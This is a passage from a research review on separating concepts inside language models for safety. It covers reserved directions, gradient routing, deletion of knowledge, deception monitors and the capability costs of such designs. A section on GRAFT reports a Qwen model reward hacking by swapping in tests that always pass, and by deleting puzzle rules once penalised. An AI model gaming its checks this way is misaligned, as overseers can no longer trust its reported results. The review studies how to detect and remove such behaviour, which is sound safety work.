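A module has its own weights, but it still writes its results into the shared residual stream. Confining virology to a module therefore doesn't give virology its own direction, and its activations can overlap with those of other subjects. Conversely, a concept can have a clean direction although thousands of weights throughout the network contribute to it. The two kinds of separation suit different uses:

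| Use | Reserved direction | Reserved parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A reading of one concept at every token | A rough sign that a subject is in use |
| Steering | Any amount, in either direction | Gradual control between off and on |
| Access for some users only | Weak, because the knowledge stays in the weights | Well suited, with one model for many users |
| Deletion before releasing the weights | Tested on colours in small autoencoders | Tested on bodies of knowledge in models of up to 5 billion parameters |

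The evidence clearly favours parameters over directions for deleting a capability. Directions are more useful for monitoring a model, since a virology module could be active on a school biology question as well as on a dangerous one.

A developer could also combine gradient routing and steering vectors, as in the California experiment, where restricting updates produced a steering direction. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt at the reverse, using steering vectors to decide the routing so that nobody has to label the bad behaviour. This worked, but not in realistic settings.

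### Confining a disposition

Most of these experiments concern knowledge, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its developers did not intend. The method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen language model. Attempts that a monitor flags as hacks update only one adapter, which the developer later deletes. Other attempts update both.

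Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it also had to return the code that tested its answer. A monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed subtler ways of cheating. When the researchers penalised the detected hacks, the model stopped replacing tests but learned to delete one of the rules instead, in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it replaced tests in up to 38% of attempts during training, but hacking fell almost to zero once the researchers deleted the adapter. Its success rate on the honest puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

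This experiment also compares GRAFT with preventative steering, which uses a direction in the model's activations. The developer adds a steering vector for reward hacking during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn the behaviour itself. Steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer honest puzzles than with GRAFT.

A larger test used Qwen3-32B, trained on recordings of other models' coding work, half of which contained hacks. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model hacked none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30%. Each method had only one training run, and Ward and colleagues note that refusing such an instruction isn't necessarily desirable.

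Some dispositions can therefore be confined, at least in part. But absorption may not be the explanation, since Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for it. In the puzzles, the subtler hacks never became common during training, probably because replacing the test already earned full reward. Ward and colleagues also describe three ways the method can fail. If the model comes to hack every time, it never practises the honest task. It may also store useful skills in the adapter that the developer deletes, or learn undetected hacks that have little in common with the detected ones.

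### Why honesty may be harder to confine than virology

Text about virology comes mostly from recognisable documents, so Roland and colleagues could label text by its source. Dishonesty is harder to label because it occurs in every kind of text, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which the text may not reveal. Reward hacking was a convenient case because the model learned most of it during a known stage of training and an automatic check could detect some of it, whereas a language model is exposed to human deception throughout pretraining.

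After the parameters that produce dishonesty are deleted, a model still has to answer questions somehow, and nothing guarantees that it will answer honestly. Deleting knowledge of virology doesn't raise this problem, because the developer wants the model to be ignorant of virology. Cloud and colleagues raise the problem for behaviour in general, since their method works only if the remaining network acts coherently. GRAFT addresses it by also training the model on tasks with the removable adapter switched off. When Ward and colleagues left out this training in six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of them.

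A lie also depends on knowledge that honest answers need. A model that misleads a patient about a drug uses the same pharmacology it would use to advise the patient well. The part specific to lying may be only a small computation that selects the false answer, and fine-tuning could probably rebuild it from a few examples. Restoring the removed biology took 92 million tokens because the fine-tuning text had to supply the biology again, whereas a model that had lost only its tendency to deceive would still have almost everything it needs to do so.

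## Whether separated representations help a model learn and generalise

Building separation into a model takes labels, tuning and sometimes extra parameters, so developers would have more reason to do it if it also improved the model's performance. Early disentanglement researchers expected it to. Locatello and colleagues list these hopes in the introduction to the 14,000-model study: later tasks would need fewer examples, learning would transfer to new tasks, and predictors could ignore irrelevant factors. Others hoped that a network that had learned "red" and "square" separately could handle a red square without having seen one before.

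These claims also matter to safety teams. A monitor for deception is a predictor trained on a model's representation, usually with few labels, and it has to work on inputs that were not in its training data.

### Learning from fewer examples

Locatello and colleagues tested the simplest later task, recovering the true factors from the code. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (an ensemble of small decision trees) on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Classifiers did not reliably learn more efficiently from codes with higher separation scores. The main exception was the dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, where boosted trees learned more efficiently from codes with high MIG or DCI disentanglement.

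Measuring efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000 can be misleading. A code that gives 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 32% with 10,000 scores 0.94, while a far more useful code that gives 70% and 95% scores only 0.74. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient for this reason. Locatello and colleagues also caution that the study's methods did not reliably produce well-separated codes, and that tasks that depend more directly on the code's structure might benefit more.

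*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used such a task, adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. In each row, one to three factors stay constant, and the solver chooses the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' codes.

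For roughly the first 20,000 training steps, networks with better-separated codes were more accurate. By 100,000 steps, the relationship had largely disappeared. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the "few-sample" period covered about 640,000 puzzles, which is a lot compared with the number of deceptive texts a person could label by hand. Locatello and colleagues later repeated the experiment with codes trained on pairs of images, and the benefit again appeared only early in training.

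### Why the correlation is weak evidence

These studies compared models that differed in many ways besides separation. The most obvious difference is informativeness, or how much information the code contains about the factors. Suppose colour and size each take a few values. One network learns the clean disc code (*c*, *s*), and another loses the size and learns (*c*, noise). Neither code mixes colour with size, but the first has a MIG of 1 and the second only 0.5, because no dimension of the second is informative about size. A predictor will also be more accurate with the first code. Someone who trained many such networks would find that MIG correlated with accuracy and might credit separation, when the cause was missing information.

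Van Steenkiste and colleagues checked for this by using reconstruction error as a rough measure of missing information. Early in training, the FactorVAE score predicted a network's accuracy much better than reconstruction error did, but late in training reconstruction error was the better predictor. This is fairly good evidence that the arrangement of the code matters early in training, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty that improved separation could also have changed something else, such as the scale or noise of the code. A cleaner experiment would compare a code with a version of it mixed by a known reversible transformation, since both contain exactly the same information.

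### Tasks that depend on few factors

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for linear mixing in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They first proved that separation makes no difference to an ordinary linear predictor. A predictor with unrestricted weights can undo the mixing in the mixed disc code, (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*). If the data determine a single best fit, it therefore makes the same predictions as from the clean code, however much data it has.

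Separation helps when the predictor may use only a few inputs. Predicting colour takes one nonzero weight with the separated code and two with the mixed one. If a representation has 100 factors and a task depends on five of them, a separated code needs five weights, but a mixed one may need all 100. Limiting the predictor to five inputs reduces overfitting with either code, but with the mixed code it can also rule out the correct predictor.

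The proofs cover which predictors remain available, and a simulation showed the gain in accuracy. When 5% of the factors mattered and examples were very scarce, lasso regression (which favours using few inputs) generalised best from the separated representation. With plenty of examples, every combination of representation and predictor did about equally well. Lachapelle and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. If a network learns one representation for many tasks, and each task's predictor may use only as many factors as the task needs, the best representation is separated. This theorem assumes infinitely many tasks that vary enough in the factors they use.

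This is probably the best argument that a reserved direction would reduce the labelled data needed for monitoring. A monitor that reads one known direction requires fitting little more than a threshold, while a probe on the whole activation vector requires fitting thousands of weights. The reduction would be smaller if deception needed several directions, as refusal does, and it would shrink as labels accumulated.

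### Ignoring a factor that should not matter

Researchers studying fairness tested whether a prediction stays the same when an irrelevant factor changes. For *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) fitted more than 90,000 classifiers to the representations from 12,600 trained image models. For each classifier, they treated one factor as the target and another as sensitive. The factors were properties such as object size and wall colour, so the study was about fairness only by analogy.

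"On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations" measured unfairness as the average distance between a classifier's overall predictions and its predictions at each value of the sensitive factor. Suppose red and blue discs are equally common, and a classifier calls 70% of red discs large but only 30% of blue ones. It calls 50% of all discs large, so its unfairness is 0.2. Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets, even though the target and the sensitive factor varied independently. Imperfect classifiers can make such errors because both factors affect the same image. The paper also proved that even the best possible classifier can be unfair when the data are entangled.

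On every data set, codes that scored as better separated gave fairer predictions, except when separation was measured by Modularity. The relationship was strongest for DCI disentanglement. But better-separated codes also gave more accurate predictions, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to be unfair. The researchers therefore compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. In that comparison, the relationship was weaker and did not always hold, such as for MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement on the toy images. They also warn that a different collection of models might have given different correlations.

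Separation may therefore make a deception monitor less sensitive to features such as the writer's dialect, but the evidence is modest. The study also did not test the harder case in which the two factors are correlated, as deception and tone often are.

### New combinations of known factors

The hope that separated factors would recombine freely did worst in experiments. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed certain images from the training data and asked whether VAEs could reconstruct them. They used tests of three difficulties:

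- Recombination to element removes a single combination of all the factors, such as ellipses of one size range and angle range in the bottom right corner.
- Recombination to range removes every image that combines two values, such as all squares in the right half. The model still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- Extrapolation removes a range of one factor altogether, such as every image with a shape in the right half.

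All the models passed the first test and failed the other two, regardless of their separation scores. A decoder given the true factor values failed too. The more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while well-separated ones drew a different shape that they had seen in that place during training. The second kind of error would be worse in a monitor, because a confident wrong reading is harder to notice than a blurred one.

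The researchers then tried a task that rewards separation. The model received two images and had to change one property of the first to match the second. The table gives the separation score and the reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

| Test | Separation score | Error on training images | Error on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
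| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, found that these failures came partly from the encoder, not only from a decoder that couldn't draw unfamiliar combinations. They chose models that separated the factors almost perfectly on the training images, with alignment scores typically above 0.95. When these models were shown a combination that had been removed from the training data, the encoder put it in the wrong place, often among the codes of combinations it had seen.

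They also trained encoders directly on labels for every factor, so that each output had to equal one true value. These encoders made the same kind of error on the removed combinations. Full supervision produced clean separation on the kinds of input that had labels but did not guarantee it on others. This result should worry safety teams most, since they also plan to separate concepts using labels.

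The models did handle new combinations of some factors, such as floor colour and wall colour, because each colour affects its own part of the image and a network can identify each one independently. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they interact. Deception seems more like shape. Whether a sentence misleads depends on what the listener already believes, so the same words can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another.

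### Later layers can mix the factors again

Concepts that are separate in the input can also become mixed in later layers. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a blurred spot at given coordinates. Separate neurons supplied the two coordinates, so the input was perfectly disentangled. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical position but left out a central region. Given coordinates in that region, the networks drew several spots by overlaying memorised images. The two coordinates became steadily more mixed from layer to layer.

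Two remedies worked. One was a penalty that made the network represent each coordinate with a few simple spatial patterns, and the other was adding training images of stripes, each showing a single coordinate. Adding stripes meant that the number of images needed for 90% accuracy grew only in proportion to the image's width, whereas with spots alone it grew roughly as the cube of the width, so that doubling the width required about eight times as many images. Liang and colleagues have not tested either remedy on language models, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a stripe would be for deception, which can hardly be shown apart from a particular conversation.

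### Evidence from current vision models

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), is more encouraging about geometry. It considers linear probes for several yes-or-no concepts, trained on only some of the possible combinations. It proves that the probes classify every combination correctly, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from, if and only if the representation is a sum of one vector per concept and changes in different concepts shift it at right angles to each other.

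The disc codes show why the angles matter. Suppose we train a probe for "red" on a small blue disc, a small red one and a large red one, but not on a large blue one.

| Disc | Clean code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Small blue | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Small red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Large red | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Large blue (new) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Standard training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. With these three examples, that boundary lies where the first number is 0.5 in both codes. The probe therefore classifies the large blue disc correctly in the clean code, where its first number is 0, but misclassifies it as red in the mixed code, where its first number is 0.6. This error occurs even though the mixed code contains all the information needed for the right answer.

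Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40–60% of the variance in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. The researchers also trained probes on 10% of the concept combinations and tested them on others, where models closer to the ideal structure did better.

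This is again a correlation across models, although here a theorem gives a reason to expect it. The held-out combinations were new to the probes, but the encoders may have seen them while training on enormous image collections. That may explain much of the contrast with the older failures. A clean geometry helps a probe if the encoder puts a new combination in the right place, and in the experiments by Montero and colleagues the encoders failed to do this. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations unclear.

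### Testing a safety concept on missing combinations

A reserved direction for deception could therefore look well separated on the developer's data but stop working when a familiar kind of deception appears in an unfamiliar setting. Holding back random labelled examples won't reveal this failure, because the test set will contain the same combinations of deception and setting as the training set. The developer has to hold back every example of a chosen combination, as in the recombination-to-range test.

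For example, a team could label text by setting and by kind of answer, then leave out all misleading omissions in medical advice:

| Setting | Honest | False statement | Misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Train | Train | Test only |
| Product sales | Train | Train | Train |
| Software support | Train | Train | Train |

The team would train the reserved direction and choose the monitor's threshold without the missing cell, then measure how many of the medical omissions the monitor catches and how often it flags new honest medical answers. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers in the trained cells but only 60% in the missing one. The team should train a second version with that cell included. If the second version catches 93%, the first failed because its training data lacked the combination. If it catches only 63%, medical omissions are hard to detect even with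 training examples. The team should also fit an ordinary probe to a model without a reserved direction, using the same labels. The separation has helped the monitor generalise only if the reserved direction performs better than that probe on the missing cell.

The team should test edits separately, because later layers may treat a new combination differently. It could suppress the direction while the model gives medical advice in situations where it is likely to leave something out, and have doctors judge whether the answers are still misleading and still medically sound. It should then repeat the whole exercise with a different combination missing each time, because one easy combination, like floor and wall colour, could make the method look more general than it is.

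Leaving a cell out of the labels is easy, but the pretraining data will probably still contain many misleading omissions about medicine. This test therefore shows whether the direction and the monitor extend to a combination seen in pretraining but missing from the labels. To test a combination that is also new to the model, the team would have to filter it out of the pretraining data, which is realistic only for small models.

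## What separation costs in capability

Developers will weigh how much separation improves a monitor or an edit against what the model loses. Training for separation can make a model discard information it needs or use up capacity that overlapping concepts would otherwise share. It can also require extra parameters, labels or computation. The total ranges from almost nothing to hundreds of times the normal training budget, depending on the design.

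### Information lost to a penalty

The β-VAE's penalty removes information even from a code that is already well separated. Suppose colour and size are independent, normally distributed and already stored in separate dimensions. Colour accounts for 1 unit of variance in the images and size for 0.05. The decoder is linear and assumes that reconstruction errors have a variance *v* of 0.02. For a factor that accounts for variance *s*² and has a mean squared reconstruction error of *D*, the network minimises

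*D*/(2*v*) + *β* × ½ ln(*s*²/*D*).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes storing information about the factor. The sum is smallest at *D* = *βv*. If *βv* is larger than *s*², storing information about the factor raises the second term more than it lowers the first, so the factor's dimension becomes passive.

| *β* | Error in colour | Error in size | Information about colour | Information about size |
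|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.96 nats | 0.46 nats |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.26 nats | 0 |

Raising *β* from 1 to 4 more than triples the total error and removes size from the code altogether, with no gain in separation. FactorVAE's extra penalty would add nothing here, because the total correlation is already zero. The β-VAE drops the factor that affects the pixels least, which may not be the least important one. A similar penalty in a language model would probably remove whatever contributes least to average prediction, which could include knowledge needed only in rare situations.

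Steerling-8B's developers met a comparable problem when they tried removing the residual, the part of the activations that no concept accounts for. Madsen and colleagues compared trial models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it. Validation loss was worse without the residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test of picking the likeliest continuation of a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31%, against 36% with the residual. Since guessing gives 25%, removing the residual erased nearly half of the model's gain over chance. Every prediction then came entirely from the concept module, but only because the model had no other source for its predictions. The developers kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how the loss in performance would grow in a larger model.

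This ablation may overstate how much capability is lost by routing everything through concepts. The unnamed concept vectors are all combinations of the same 256 vectors, so without the residual, anything the named concepts missed had to fit into 256 dimensions, whereas the trial model's activations had 2,304. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described an earlier version with no residual, in which each unnamed concept had its own learned vector. Across three model sizes, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same as that of ordinary models. The 256-dimension limit could explain why the later result was so much worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

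Both versions could carry information outside their named concepts. In the earlier one, unlabelled concepts could carry about as much information as an ordinary model does. A model with only named concepts would presumably lose much more capability, because even 33,000 topics don't specify which word comes next.

### Room for overlapping concepts

Ordinary models save space through superposition, in which rarely active concepts share dimensions with little loss of accuracy, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Reserving a direction for deception loses this saving because the direction goes unused whenever the text has nothing to do with deception.

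Separating a short list of concepts should reduce capability only slightly. Reserving 20 of 4,096 dimensions takes up 0.5% of the width. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, so confining the other concepts to the remaining dimensions increases their typical overlap by about 0.25%. If 400 of them are active at strength 1 in random directions, the interference along any other concept's direction has a standard deviation of √400/√4,096, or about 0.31. Reserving the 20 dimensions raises that figure by less than 0.001.

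Keeping every concept at right angles to every other limits the number of concepts to the number of dimensions. Steerling-8B's concept module has nearly 135,000 concepts, named and unnamed, in 4,096 dimensions, or about 33 per dimension. A large model may have far more. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of up to 34 million interpretable features in one version of Claude. To give each of those its own perpendicular direction, a model would have to be about 8,300 times as wide as Steerling-8B, and a square weight matrix of that width would have about 69 million times as many entries.

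The 0.5% estimate could still be too low. Refusal involved up to five perpendicular directions in the models that Wollschläger and colleagues studied, and 20 concepts with five directions each would take up 2.4% of the width. The estimate also doesn't account for concepts that overlap for a good reason. If a model uses the same features to represent deception and honest mistakes, a rule against overlap forces it either to learn those features twice or to do one of the tasks worse. Even one direction can take up a large share of a small model's width, as in the four-dimensional colour autoencoder, where it took up a quarter.

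Abstract concepts may also be easier to represent as directions at all in wider models. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes to tell prompts describing positive emotions from prompts describing negative ones, then tested the probes on emotions left out of the training data. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions than in narrower ones. When they plotted the last layer's activations in two dimensions, the two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 hidden dimensions.

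This doesn't establish that width was the cause. The models came from different families, and the wider ones generally also had more parameters and different training. A probe with more inputs can fit more patterns by chance, but the test on new emotions makes that explanation less likely. A better experiment would train models that differ only in width.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment because it compares models trained with the same recipe. For a given amount of compute, larger models trained on less text detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept the named and unnamed parts more independent. Training on more text mainly improved the match between each concept's vector and its name. Guide Labs suggests that larger representations have more room for a large vocabulary of concepts, but these models also grew deeper as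 they grew wider.

The trend across small models predicted Steerling-8B's independence loss poorly. The actual loss was 1.55, where lower is better. Guide Labs reports that this beat the forecast, which is true of the 2.16 forecast from total compute. But the forecast that treated parameters and text separately, which fitted the small models better, was 0.62. Compared with that forecast, Steerling-8B is considerably more entangled than a model of its size should be.

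### Parameters and labels

Steerling-8B's concept module has two large matrices for the named concepts, one to detect them and one to represent them. With a fixed list of concepts, these matrices grow in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with the number of layers times the square of the width. The module's share of the parameters therefore falls quickly as the model grows.

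| Parameters without the module | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% |

At 8 billion parameters the share is about 4%, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in frontier models. This assumes that the list of concepts stays the same. But they hope eventually to have millions of concepts, and if the list grew as fast as the model, the share would not fall so far.

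Labelling the training data also uses compute. The annotator had about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.24 trillion tokens. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. This estimate excludes building the concept list and training the annotator. A safety team would have a much shorter list, but labelling might need careful human judgement, so people's time could cost more than the computation.

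### Steerling-8B's scaling study

To measure the effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were autoregressive, predicting one token at a time from left to right, and two were diffusion models like Steerling-8B. Only one family of each type had the concept module. For each compute budget, the researchers found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law in which the best loss is proportional to *C*^*α*, where *C* is compute. They also estimated the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

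| Type of model | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Irreducible loss without concepts | Irreducible loss with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.857 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.658 | 1.942 |

An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times as much compute reduces the loss by 13%, and −0.070 means a reduction of 15%, so the models with concepts improved faster. The developers conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset to the loss rather than one that grows with compute.

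The data give some evidence that the capability penalty doesn't grow with scale, at least at small scale. But the exponents differ, so the gap changes with compute. If these trends continued, the loss of the diffusion models with concepts would improve by about 4% relative to the ordinary ones with every tenfold increase in compute, and they would eventually overtake them. The developers think the exponents are too steep. In the smallest models, the concept module is larger than everything else combined and uses its parameters poorly, which raises the loss at the low end of the curve and makes the later improvement look faster.

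The irreducible losses also show that the fits can't be reliable for very large models. These losses should depend mainly on how predictable the text is, and adding a concept module can't make the text more predictable. Yet the fits imply that adding one would lower the loss by about 0.7 nats per token in the limit.

Extending the diffusion power law to Steerling-8B's training compute predicts a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A formula that includes the irreducible loss came closer, predicting 2.61. The developers present this as evidence that people can plan interpretable models as reliably as ordinary ones. That is partly fair, but the comparison is with smaller models of the same kind, so it doesn't show how an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have performed.

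The study also covers a limited range of compute. The scaling runs used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the ordinary families stop at 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Models with and without concepts used the same amount at only two points, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and nearly the same amount at a third.

Developers most need to know the difference in loss at equal compute. Madsen and colleagues plot this difference and describe it as small and constant, but they don't state its size in nats. Even a small difference can take a lot of compute to make up, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. At an exponent of −0.060, making up for a loss 1% higher takes 18% more compute, and 5% higher takes about 2.3 times the compute. For a model with a loss of 3 nats, those differences are only 0.03 and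 0.15 nats, which would look minor on most plots.

The best model size is uncertain too. For diffusion models with concepts, the technical report gives the exponent for how the best size grows with compute as 0.503 in a table and 0.686 in the accompanying text. The exponent without concepts is 0.632, which lies between the two, so it is unclear whether adding the module makes the best size smaller or larger.

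### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
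| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

The developers say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those trained with comparable compute. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of its scores on the two mathematics tests. Without those tests, it has the lowest average in the table. On the full set, it is ten points behind LLaDA, which is the closest comparison because it is a masked diffusion model of the same size that used only about twice the compute. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while LLaDA averaged 54.7.

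These comparisons don't isolate the cost of interpretability, because the models differ in data, architecture and training methods as well as compute. Steerling-8B's developers attribute some of its weaknesses to other causes. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter after a pretraining schedule hid too many of the input tokens. The pretraining data also contained little mathematics or code. A later stage with more of both raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%, a gain that accounts for most of its advantage over the two older models. An ordinary model trained in the same way might have scored higher, lower or about the same.

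A fair test would require training an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and schedule but no concept module. The pretraining run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, which is probably why the developers didn't repeat it. They did test one part of the method, steering training, by comparing two trial runs that differed only in that part. Scores on five benchmarks differed by no more than 1.6 percentage points, with some higher and some lower. Teaching the model to respond to its concept vectors therefore seems to have very little effect on capability.

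### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling-8B constrains only the last step before the output. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

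The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. What remained was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. The part that closed strings had nine connections, and the researchers could explain what each did. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

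Making circuits this clear takes a great deal of compute. For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both, but the optimiser still has to process every position in every matrix, including the zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion positions to process. Gao and colleagues say that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Mack and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' estimate that training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training an ordinary model.

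One way to avoid the cost is to leave the capable model unchanged. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations at each layer. Researchers could then study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and this approach wouldn't make anything in the deployed model easier to delete.

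Mack and colleagues found a design that needs fewer resources and allows concepts to overlap, but limits how much. Their ParityTransformer has a layer of sparse features before every MLP. Formulas fix the direction of each feature in advance, so the model doesn't have to store or load a large table of learned vectors. The formulas also keep the cosine similarity between any two features to at most 2/√*d* + 1/*d*, which is about 0.045 in the larger model's 2,048 dimensions.

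The ParityTransformer, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, slightly outperformed an ordinary model trained on 3 billion tokens. Counting the extra computation per token, the researchers estimate that it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level. Its features matched or outperformed those of a sparse autoencoder on several probing and steering tests.

Fixed directions alone aren't enough for a safety team, because nobody chooses which concept each one will represent. The positive and negative sides of a direction also usually had unrelated meanings, so deleting the direction could remove two concepts, as it did with red and cyan.

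### Which designs should be cheap

The loss in capability seems to depend mostly on how much of the model a design constrains and on whether the model has an unconstrained route for everything else.

| Design | Likely cost in capability or compute |
|---|---|
| A few reserved directions | Under 1% of the width of a large model, plus labels |
| Removable modules for a few subjects | Small in most experiments, with some extra parameters |
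| Named concepts alongside unnamed ones and a residual | Apparently small in trial models, unknown at 8 billion parameters |
| Sparse features before every MLP | 8 to 14 times the training compute |
| Everything through named concepts | Probably severe |
| Sparse weights throughout | 100 to 1,000 times the training compute |
| Every concept at right angles | Impractical for large models |

Designs that preserve most of a model's capability leave it an unconstrained route, such as Steerling-8B's residual and unnamed concepts or everything outside a few reserved directions, but leakage happens through that same route. The more thoroughly a developer closes it, the more capability the model loses. For monitoring, a developer might accept some leakage and lose almost no capability. Reliable deletion probably needs extra penalties or routed updates, whose drawbacks include damage to related abilities.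 Selective Gradient Masking, for example, damaged performance in subjects close to biology.

The figure for reserved directions is calculated from width, and nobody has yet measured the loss of capability in a large language model. Training could also reduce capability in ways unrelated to width. For example, Safe Transformer's switch is a single bit, but the model was worse at school mathematics after the training that installed it. A developer could measure the loss by training pairs of small models on the same data, one with the reserved directions and one without, at several sizes and with several random seeds. It would be best to report the difference as the extra compute needed to make up for it, with separate figures for abilities close to the reserved concepts.
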